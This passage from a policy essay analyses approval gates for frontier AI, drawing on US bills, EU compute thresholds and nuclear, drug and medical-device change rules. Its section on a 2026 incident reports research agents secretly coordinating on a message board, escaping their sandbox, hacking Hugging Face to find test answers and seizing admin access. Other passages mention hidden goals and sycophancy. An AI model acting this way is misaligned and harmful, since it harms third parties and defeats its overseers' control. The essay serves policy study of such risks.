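The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run a testing program for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, possibly including code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

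This resembles prior approval, but the bill makes release conditional on the developer's cooperation and sets no score that a model has to reach. A developer that handed over everything could release the virus model even after a terrible result. But the duty to provide material "on request" has no obvious limit, so a worried official could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more, much as China's regulator can by withholding a filing number. A developer that launched before answering would take a large financial risk.

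Under true prior approval, the developer would have to run the bigger trial, because uncertainty would count against release. If the model proved harmless, the public would have waited five or six weeks longer than planned for its benefits. Two detailed designs for such a system came from outside Congress. One is the scheme in *Certified Safe*, and the other is a 2024 model law from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The model law, which Mowshowitz describes in *RTFB*, would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with emergency powers. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress also proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

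Weaker schemes have fared better politically. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Its analysis ends in June 2026, before that summer's AI incidents raised interest in stronger powers.

| Proposal | Who decides | What would stop a release | Who has to make the case | What follows a bad test result |
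|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Nothing, once CAISI has finished or missed its deadline | Nobody has to persuade anyone | The developer explains how it manages the risk and may release |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary | The verifier recommends corrections; the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model |
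| Anthropic's framework | An agency, or a court if lawmakers prefer | One of four listed violations | The agency | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on existing models |
| Senate draft | The federal government | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Not settled, but the developer has to sue | The government may block the release |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | A serious and immediate danger | Not settled | Emergency authority to stop the model |
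| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department | The department may ask the court to block the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Failure to cooperate with testing | The developer has to comply | Nothing automatic |
| Prior approval | The authority | The lack of a yes | The developer | The model stays unreleased until better evidence satisfies the authority |

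### Dangerous models and dangerous uses

A common objection to all these schemes is that they examine the wrong thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model usually lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. In their example, the text of a phishing email may look like any other business message, because the harmful part is the link or attachment the criminal adds. An email filter can catch that, but the model that wrote the text can't. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), which advises governments to regulate sectors rather than technologies.

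The objection is right about most everyday harms. Holding back a general-purpose model because someone may use it for fraud or unfair hiring would make little sense when banks and employers already answer to regulators. The objection is less convincing for the virus example, because people who grow viruses at home don't belong to a regulated sector, and the developer is one of the few parties that can act before the harm occurs. It is also less convincing for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, which could cause harm without a malicious user.

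Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outsiders to test models as an early warning, so that society could strengthen its other defenses in time. Their argument supports review, and the dispute is over whether those defenses will be ready. A company can patch software in weeks, but vaccines and protective equipment take much longer, so the case for a veto is stronger in biology than in most other areas.

A gate can also restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access, as the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to do. In the virus case, the Secretary could leave the model available to most users and block access only to the version that customers can retrain.

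### Open and foreign models

An approval gate in one country does not cover every powerful model. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that a given capability keeps getting cheaper to build, so a licensing system would have to monitor a growing number of developers.

The FRONTIER Act illustrates the reach and limits of a national veto. An emergency order under the Act covers altered versions of a model and, unless the order provides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who has already downloaded the weights and runs them independently is outside the order. A foreign company that sells access to Americans is easier to reach, because the government can block the sale, much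 as it can turn away an unapproved drug at the border.

An approval gate mostly gives governments time. If a comparable model will be free to download in eight months, refusing a domestic release prevents at most eight months of the added danger. That delay can be valuable if governments use it to prepare, and Anthropic devotes the second half of its framework to such preparation, including stockpiles of protective equipment and early-warning systems for outbreaks. If they don't, the main effect may be to move customers abroad. The case for prior approval is stronger for models with published weights, which nobody can recall, than for closed models, where a quick veto may be enough.

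### Costs for newcomers

Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that licensing would concentrate the industry, and that the flaws of a few models would then affect everyone relying on them. Khan argues more narrowly that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint work as a "tollbooth" for a startup about to enter the frontier tier. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is and who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither.

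Supporters usually reply that small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's framework covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A company that size can afford an evaluator. Delay is a bigger burden, because Google can withstand a 45-day suspension of one model more easily than a startup with only one product can. This is a reason to prefer a veto to prior approval, since a veto does little to delay a newcomer unless officials use it.

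Exemptions can also leave gaps in oversight. To count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A well-funded laboratory could spend $20 billion on AI over three years, earn $1 billion and never have to hire a licensed verifier. Its low revenue would not make its model any safer. The Secretary's emergency powers would still apply, but the Secretary would have less information for deciding when to use them. Castro's principles include treating firms equally whatever their size, which would close this gap but bring back the burden on startups.

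### Software as speech

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that require official permission to speak or publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was such a restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

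Model weights fit the second case better. People don't read the billions of numbers in them for meaning, and a rule about help with viruses is aimed at a function. A rule that required approval of a chatbot's political opinions would instead be aimed at expression. But courts haven't settled how much protection weights or chatbot answers get. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

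If a court treated a release as speech, the details of the gate would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to meeting those conditions. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses would conduct the hearing, and courts mostly could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Developers could still bring constitutional claims in the meantime. Prior approval with the burden on the developer would be the hardest to defend, especially for published weights, because the regulated act is publication itself.

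## Deciding which models and later changes need approval

Whatever power the authority has, the law must define which models it covers and which later changes to an approved model need a new decision. Officials will waste time on harmless models and trivial updates if the definitions are too broad, while definitions that are too narrow let a developer get approval once and then change the model substantially without another review.

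### Training compute

Most laws and bills start from training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. That puts it above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), but below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a much lower figure, 10^23, as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all.

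Compute only approximates capability, and the relation between them changes. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. *Certified Safe* uses a compute threshold as its entry filter, but lists the possibility that the filter may be inadequate as one of its five main challenges.

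The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, but lowering them would presumably take another act of Congress. Raising the threshold helps when models trained with 10^26 operations become ordinary and harmless, but it doesn't address smaller models that become dangerous.

Compute thresholds also miss abilities copied from another model through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers. Suppose the 300-billion-parameter model above writes 100 billion tokens of answers. At about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 10^22 operations. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including those answers, takes another 3 × 10^24. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate training data, but here that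 adds only 2%, and the total stays well below the 10^25 threshold.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. But a developer who copies a competitor's model without permission is unlikely to disclose it. Anthropic therefore wants channels for companies to report such copying to the government and to each other.

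### Cost, company size and capability

Some proposals add a minimum training cost, such as the $100 million in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Certified Safe*, the most capable models cost roughly that much at the time, compared with $600,000 for the largest training investment of 2017. A cost threshold is easy for legislators to understand, but as chips get cheaper, a model can fall below it without being any safer.

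Thresholds based on company size mainly exist to spare startups. Anthropic combines its compute threshold with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending. The middle tier, whose members must publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits, starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a laboratory with no revenue falls outside it however much it spends. Requiring only one of the two is better, because research spending is a better indicator of what a laboratory can build than sales are. Both versions still exempt a small company that has copied a dangerous model.

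Measuring a model's capabilities avoids these problems by testing directly for what matters. The main example is the US government's classified benchmark of cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that a company can't refuse the resulting label even if it declines to hand over its model, and that the label rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest," as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The order's text in the Federal Register says only that officials will share assessments with developers "as appropriate."

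The label currently leads to little more than an invitation to cooperate, so the secrecy does limited harm. Under a mandatory gate, the same secrecy could leave a company unsure whether its release was legal. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing the threshold and some sample tasks while keeping the real questions secret, as examiners do.

A capability threshold is also circular, because officials have to test a model to find out whether the law lets them test it. The EU gets around this by combining a compute threshold with case-by-case decisions. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue until the European Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its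 own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is probably the best existing design for deciding which models to cover, though it still depends on someone noticing that a model below the threshold is dangerous.

### Changes under current AI rules

A model's abilities can grow after approval through fine-tuning, new tools or more computing at run time, which lets the model work longer on each question. Current AI rules barely cover this. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write a rule setting the criteria.

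The EU has a numerical test for when a modified model counts as new, but it applies only to companies other than the original developer. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. The original developer's own later work never creates a new model, however much compute it uses, according to *EU Commission* (2025) by Orrick, another law firm. This is tolerable in the EU because the developer's duties last for the model's whole life. In an approval system, it would be a loophole, because the developer could get one approval and never need another.

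Training compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects a model's behavior. In May 2025, an unauthorized edit to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, used no training compute but led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic proposes a more useful trigger, although it would require only a new public report. A developer would have to publish one when it offers the public a model that is materially more capable in a listed risk category than any it has deployed before, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Regulators of reactors, drugs and medical devices have drawn similar distinctions in much more detail.

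### The nuclear rule

An American nuclear plant operates under a license backed by a safety analysis, which describes the plant and evaluates possible accidents. Operators constantly replace parts and revise procedures. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets them do so without prior approval, provided that the change doesn't alter the license's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. A change that meets any of the criteria needs a license amendment first. The table groups the eight criteria and gives a rough AI equivalent for each.

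| Effects that require a license amendment | A possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident, or in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | The model more often helps with a listed harm, or its filters fail more often |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction | The model gives more useful help when a filter fails |
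| A new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | The model can cause a kind of harm that the original review didn't consider |
| A breach of, or change to, a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The developer loosens a limit on access or on what the model may do |
| A departure from the approved method of evaluation | The developer replaces the agreed test with one that gives a better result |

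Without the last criterion, an operator could get around the others by changing how it calculates the risk. Operators must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change needed no amendment, and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every two years.

The rule failed at San Onofre in California. Starting in 2009, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors without prior approval. In 2012, one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found premature wear in both units. The NRC later attributed the wear to vibration caused by design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The plant closed permanently in 2013.

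The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether the company should have sought NRC approval first. Utility Dive reported that a former senior NRC official told the investigators it should have, and that a full review might have found the flaw. The NRC responded by clarifying its guidance and training its staff, according to its *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015).

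A reviewer could have missed the vibration problem too. But the case is still a warning for AI, because even with an enormous financial interest in getting the replacement right, Edison put a serious change in the category that needs no permission.

### The drug rule

Drug companies also sort their own changes, but the FDA sees more of them beforehand. eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sets out how a company must handle a change to an approved drug:

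- If a change has "substantial potential" to harm the drug's quality, strength or purity in ways that affect safety or effectiveness, the company must wait for approval.
- If the potential is moderate, the company files the change and may distribute the drug after 30 days. The FDA can stop the clock by telling the company that the change needs approval or that information is missing.
- If the potential is minimal, the company reports the change in its next annual report.
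- Some changes can take effect as soon as the FDA receives the filing. They include stronger warnings, dosage instructions that make the drug safer to use, and the removal of false claims.

Under this process, a company has to wait before it can weaken a warning. To use a different active ingredient, it needs to file a new application instead.

Under a rule in the Federal Register (2008), a drug company can strengthen a warning without prior approval only if it has newly acquired information and enough evidence that the drug causes the problem. Without that condition, companies might add speculative warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and patients would find it harder to spot the real ones. Changes to the Highlights, the summary at the top of the label, generally need prior approval even if they make a warning stronger.

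An AI developer allowed to fix a known flaw without waiting for approval could also hardly blame a queue at the agency for leaving the flaw in place. A similar issue arose in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sued the drug's maker over an inadequate warning. The Supreme Court let the verdict against the company stand, partly because the company could have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA.

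### Advance plans for medical AI

Medical devices that contain AI may need retraining every few months, which would be slow if each new version required its own application. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain, and the agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

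1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, with the required results fixed in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A change that follows the plan needs no further application, but a significant change outside it generally requires one, and departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

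In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it remains about as good at catching real emergencies. A retrained version that meets those targets can go straight into use. Another retrained version turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability because it isn't in the plan.

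An advance plan for a frontier model would have to include tests for abilities that nobody intended to add, because users will find those abilities even if the developer doesn't advertise them. Doctors, by contrast, will probably not rely on a medical device's unexpected ability if the maker leaves it out of its advertising.

In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned improvement to ventilator software but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer has to submit a new application, for much the same reason that a nuclear operator can't change its method of evaluation.

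### Fixes and expansions

All three systems treat a change differently depending on whether it may raise the risk. The drug rule is the clearest example, since drug makers can strengthen a warning immediately but must wait for approval to weaken one. The nuclear criteria mostly concern increases in risk, so operators can usually make improvements without permission. Advance plans for medical AI cover changes that maintain or improve safety or effectiveness.

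The reason is that delaying an expansion costs the public a benefit, whereas delaying a fix leaves a known flaw in use. Suppose a flaw causes harm *h* per day and a review would take *t* days. The proposed patch has a probability *q* of backfiring, in which case it adds harm *d* per day until the developer notices and reverses it after *r* days. Letting the patch go ahead is better when

(1 − *q*)*ht* > *qdr*.

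Say a review takes 30 days and a patch has a 10% chance of backfiring, which would add five times the original harm and take three days to reverse. The left side is then 27*h* and the right side is 1.5*h*, so waiting would be a bad mistake. But the result depends heavily on the reversal time, *r*. A developer that hosts its model can restore the old version within hours, so immediate patches make much more sense for closed models than for published weights.

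### Side effects and misleading labels

The arithmetic assumes that a fix solves the problem without creating new ones. That is fairly safe for a drug label, since changing the label doesn't alter the pill. But retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change its behavior elsewhere. The model may start refusing legitimate questions from hospitals, or learn to hide the unwanted behavior.

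Such effects can be hard to predict, even for ordinary updates. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had passed the company's main tests. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, since a developer can quickly reverse a change to a model it hosts.

Medical device software has a useful precedent here too. Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*, a manufacturer only has to document a change made "solely" to strengthen cybersecurity, as the National Law Review explains. That works only if the change doesn't affect the device's performance, according to the Digital Medicine Society. For AI, an immediate safety patch could have to meet four conditions:

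1. The developer identifies the flaw and has new evidence of it.
2. The patch restricts the model and loosens nothing. If it changes the weights, the developer first reruns an agreed set of tests and finds no significant increase in dangerous abilities.
3. The developer keeps the old version and can restore it quickly.
4. The developer files the patch and the test results the same day, and the authority can order it to reverse the change.

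If a retrained version fails the tests, the developer shouldn't have to leave the flaw in place. It could immediately add a filter or switch off the affected feature, and submit the retrained version for approval.

If developers label their own updates, those with a launch date to meet have a reason to call an expansion a safety update. San Onofre suggests that companies can also misjudge a change in good faith. The law should therefore classify an update by its effects rather than its purpose. If an update combines a fix with an expansion, the whole package should wait for approval unless the developer separates them. Officials could also audit a random sample of changes that went ahead without approval.

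Small changes also need attention, because ten updates that each add a little risk could together add a lot without any of them needing approval. The FDA's guidance requires device makers to consider the combined effect of all their software changes. For an AI model, this means comparing each new version with the version officials approved, rather than with the one before it.

### Six updates to one model

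Suppose an authority has approved a closed model with a web search tool, a ten-minute limit on how long it can work on a question, and filters against requests for help with viruses and cyberattacks. With the filters off, the model completes 310 of 1,000 test tasks that involve breaking into computers. The approval lets that score rise to 360 before the developer needs a new decision. (With only 100 tasks, luck alone would often move the result by five percentage points.)

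The developer now proposes six updates and tests each one separately. "Notify" means the developer tells the authority ten days ahead and may proceed unless officials decide the change needs approval.

| Update | Tasks completed | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks a newly discovered trick for getting virus instructions | 310 | Go ahead | It only restricts the model, and the developer can remove it within minutes |
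| Fine-tuning for better Portuguese | 318 | Notify | It changes the weights, but the score stays within the limit and nobody is harmed by ten days' delay |
| A 30-minute limit on working time instead of ten | 335 | Notify | The weights stay the same, but the model becomes more capable |
| A tool that lets the model run programs on customers' computers | 322 | Wait | It creates a new way to cause harm, which the score doesn't capture |
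| Retraining with 40% of the original compute | 420 | Wait | The score is far above the limit |
| A "safety update" that tightens the virus filter and loosens the cyberattack filter | 310 | Wait | It weakens a safeguard, whatever the developer calls it |

The developer could split the last update and introduce the tighter virus filter immediately. In the EU, the retraining would count as a new model if a customer did it, but not if the original developer did.

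The two "notify" updates also leave the developer less room for later changes without approval. If their effects simply add up, the model now completes 343 tasks. A later update that adds 20 more would take the total past 360 and need approval, even though the same update would not have needed it if it had come first.

The decision about the new tool is the most debatable. The developer might reasonably argue that customers control what the tool can reach, and a version that could only read selected files might need only notice. The Portuguese update could have gone ahead without the ten-day wait if the developer had included it in an advance plan, with the tests and limits already agreed.

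## Deciding whether training runs and internal use need approval

A developer can train a frontier model and use it internally for months without ever releasing it. If the law requires approval only for releases, officials have no say over such a model, however capable it is. Requiring approval for training and internal use would cover these models, but officials would have to decide earlier, on weaker evidence, about activities that are easier to hide.

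### Risks before release

The simplest reason to require approval before release is that a foreign government could already have stolen a model by the time officials examine it for release. A trained model's weights amount to a single computer file, and a thief who copies it gets something the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make. *Certified Safe* cites research by the think tank RAND, which found current security insufficient and doubted that even large investments would keep out the most capable states.

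Staff at the leading developers also use unreleased models to write code and carry out research, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions will have. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, describes two dangers. A model with hidden goals could use its part in the research to pass those goals on to its successors. Or a company could automate so much of its research that it pulled far ahead of everyone else and gained enormous power before outsiders noticed. Both scenarios are largely theoretical, as far as outsiders can tell.

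Harm can also begin while a developer is testing a model. That was mostly theoretical too until July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It meant to keep most of the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) away from the internet and from each other. On May 12, one agent left a note for others on a shared internal service, and this grew into a message board. By the end of the month, agents had also reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not recognize the outage's significance. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. By July 8, agents had set up a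 new board.

The test had 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck started looking for the answers elsewhere. From July 10 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but continued anyway. None of this improved the agents' scores, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

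About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 used the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, and that it disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on July 19, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. OpenAI connected the incident to Hugging Face on July 20 and went public the next day.

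OpenAI then locked away the main model's weights, delayed its frontier training runs and tightened its monitoring and internet controls. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the full details of the attack and $100 million of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything. No American law required OpenAI to get permission before resuming testing or training.

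The damage was limited, but Booth says similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But in September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* called the Hugging Face incident the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its own models.

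A release gate would not have covered the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models, played a smaller part, so approving a model for public release doesn't guarantee how it will behave in a test with weaker safeguards. A release gate might even increase this risk, because it would make developers run more tests of dangerous abilities, which often require lowering a model's safeguards.

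A gate between training and internal use would also have come late, since the trouble started during training. Before training, officials could have examined only OpenAI's precautions, and they might well have missed the technical weaknesses, some of which nobody knew about. The organizational failure looks easier to prevent. A license could have required OpenAI to suspend testing as soon as anyone saw an agent on the internet without permission, and to find out why before resuming.

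### The stages of *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* remains the most detailed plan for a gate that starts before training. It applies to models that will take more than 10^26 operations to train, although its imaginary regulator could add a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design. A board of independent experts and senior officials would oversee each project. An application for a training authorization would need the model description, the checkpoint forecasts, and a timetable of how much compute each part of training will use. The safety measures would have to cope with a model somewhat more capable than the forecast, and the security checks would cover the data centers and every place that holds the weights or gives access to them.

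The forecasts are the most original part. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks a third of the way through training, 20% after two thirds and 30% at the end, give or take five percentage points. If the model scores 13% at the first checkpoint, training continues. If it scores 28%, which is close to the forecast for the finished model, the developer has to revise its predictions and probably improve its security, and the board can order a pause. This gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly, because it would pay for unnecessary security if it predicted too high and risk an interruption if it predicted too low.

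During training, the regulator leads on the list of requirements and the developer leads on the experiments that will test them. This follows aviation, where requirements can be very exact. Emergency lights, for instance, must work for at least ten minutes after a landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For AI, *Certified Safe* suggests that a model found to be able to use the internet by itself might have to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

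After training, the developer runs the tests, using methods that draw out the most harmful things the model can do. Officials have full access to the model, watch some of the tests and repeat a secret sample of them. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can submit more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission to release it in a more limited way.

Any use that the deployment card doesn't allow is illegal, including internal use. A model that only trusted employees will use may face fewer requirements, such as those about bias. After approval, the developer and the regulator periodically retest the model with the latest tools for drawing out its capabilities. The developer reports accidents and near misses, and inspectors visit. The approval doesn't need regular renewal.

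This system might not have prevented the July incident. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers run dangerous experiments in a protected environment, and OpenAI had one. The regulator would have needed people who could judge whether many persistent agents could escape from it.

### A license to develop

Anderljung and colleagues discuss a lighter version, in which a license to develop a frontier model would complement a license to deploy one widely. To get the development license, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. The closest precedent they give is experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under restrictions even before they are for sale.

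This license would mostly certify the company's precautions, so officials wouldn't need to predict exactly what a model will be able to do. But the paper describes licensing as one option among several, warranted only for the riskiest activities. It also says the models of 2023 did not appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. That assessment is out of date, now that OpenAI itself rates a model "Critical" for cyber capability.

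Apollo Research puts more of the responsibility on companies. Its report recommends that they extend their safety policies to internal use, decide which people and systems may use a model, and set up a technical team and an oversight board to supervise it. Governments would get information about this but would not have to approve each model. In principle, it would be fairly simple to turn this plan into co-signature by requiring a public official's consent as well as the company board's, but the official would then depend on a file that the company had prepared for itself.

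### Approving a model that doesn't exist yet

The most basic objection to a gate before training is that there is no model to test yet. The first major gate in *Certified Safe* therefore can't rest on experiments, even though the plan's definition of approval regulation requires them. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's general performance will improve with more compute, but specific abilities sometimes appear without warning, and *Certified Safe* admits that its forecasting methods may miss them. It would also allow wide margins of error for especially novel models, which are the most likely to have unexpected abilities.

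Supporters can reply that even a wrong forecast is useful, because it shows officials that the developer doesn't understand its model. Many of the important checks before training also have little to do with the model, so officials can inspect locks, staff access, network connections and alarm procedures in an empty data center. A training gate resembles the old construction permit for a nuclear plant more than the approval of a drug, because it can establish that a site is fit for dangerous work but not that the resulting model is safe.

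The number of experiments is a more awkward problem. A large developer may carry out thousands of training runs a year, and a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes nearly all of them. But suppose a developer wants to try 500 variations on a base model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, and each variation adds 1%. If the law counts each run separately, every variation uses only 2 × 10^24 operations and none needs approval, so the law would miss the kind of later training in which OpenAI's agents learned to misbehave. If the law adds the base model's operations to each variation's, all 500 need approval, which would overwhelm the regulator.

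The government could instead approve a program of experiments. The developer would get a single authorization for all runs that use a specified base model, facilities and safeguards, and would need a new decision only if a result fell outside the forecast. The idea is borrowed from the advance plans for medical AI. It would cut the 500 applications to one, but the government would have to trust the developer to report the results that matter.

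### Secrets and lost time

An application for training authorization would contain some of a company's most valuable information, including the model's design and training data. The regulator would also become a target for spies, especially if it held copies of the weights. *Certified Safe* proposes strict secrecy rules and a waiting period before officials can take jobs at AI companies.

Officials could also do much of their work on the developer's premises. After the July incident, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the report's conclusions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was cooperating after an embarrassing public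 failure, and a regulator would need a legal right to the same access in ordinary circumstances.

Delay is harder to avoid. *Certified Safe* counts the burden on American competitiveness among its plan's "deep" difficulties, which need much more work before the plan can succeed. It notes that the FDA cut its median review time for new drugs from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even an 11-month review would be too slow for AI, where the paper estimates that no lead lasts longer than a year.

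The delay would affect safety research too. Researchers who study whether models deceive people, or who build monitors to catch them, often need the most capable model available. If approval takes three months, they spend that time studying an older model that may not have the problem yet. An exemption could give safety researchers access before anyone uses the model for other work. The July incident began with the sort of test this exemption would cover, so early access would need conditions, such as a limited number of agents, no connection to critical systems and someone with the authority to stop the work at night.

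### Catching secret use

*Certified Safe* argues that a ban on unapproved training is relatively easy to enforce because only a few data centers can handle a frontier model. The argument relied partly on a 2023 executive order that required the owners of those data centers to report to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even so, the data centers are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a city.

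Unapproved internal use is much easier to hide than training. Suppose the 300-billion-parameter model from the compute example took 90 days to train, at about 3 × 10^23 operations a day. If 1,000 engineers then each process 10 million tokens a day with it, the company needs about 6 × 10^21 operations a day. That is 2% of the daily compute used in training, and from outside it would look like any other work in the data center. *Certified Safe* therefore calls unapproved internal use a deep problem. A company could pass every inspection during training, then copy the model and quietly give it to its engineers.

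*Certified Safe* proposes whistleblowers as the main defense against cheating. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cheated emissions tests, and regulators learned the truth when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them. The paper recommends legal protection and rewards for people in AI companies who do the same. It also argues that most companies will probably comply, because a company caught cheating would face slower and stricter approvals for its next models.

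That deterrent is probably weakest when it matters most, because a company that believes it is months away from automating its own research may care little about future approvals and may need to tell only a few trusted employees. A company also can't report what it doesn't know about, and in 2026 outside testers found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own internal agents.

These difficulties are a good reason not to rely on a gate for internal use to catch a determined cheat, but a weaker reason to have no gate. Most large companies have lawyers, auditors and thousands of employees, and follow most rules even when nobody is watching. Without a rule, a whistleblower would also have no violation to report.

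### Narrower rules

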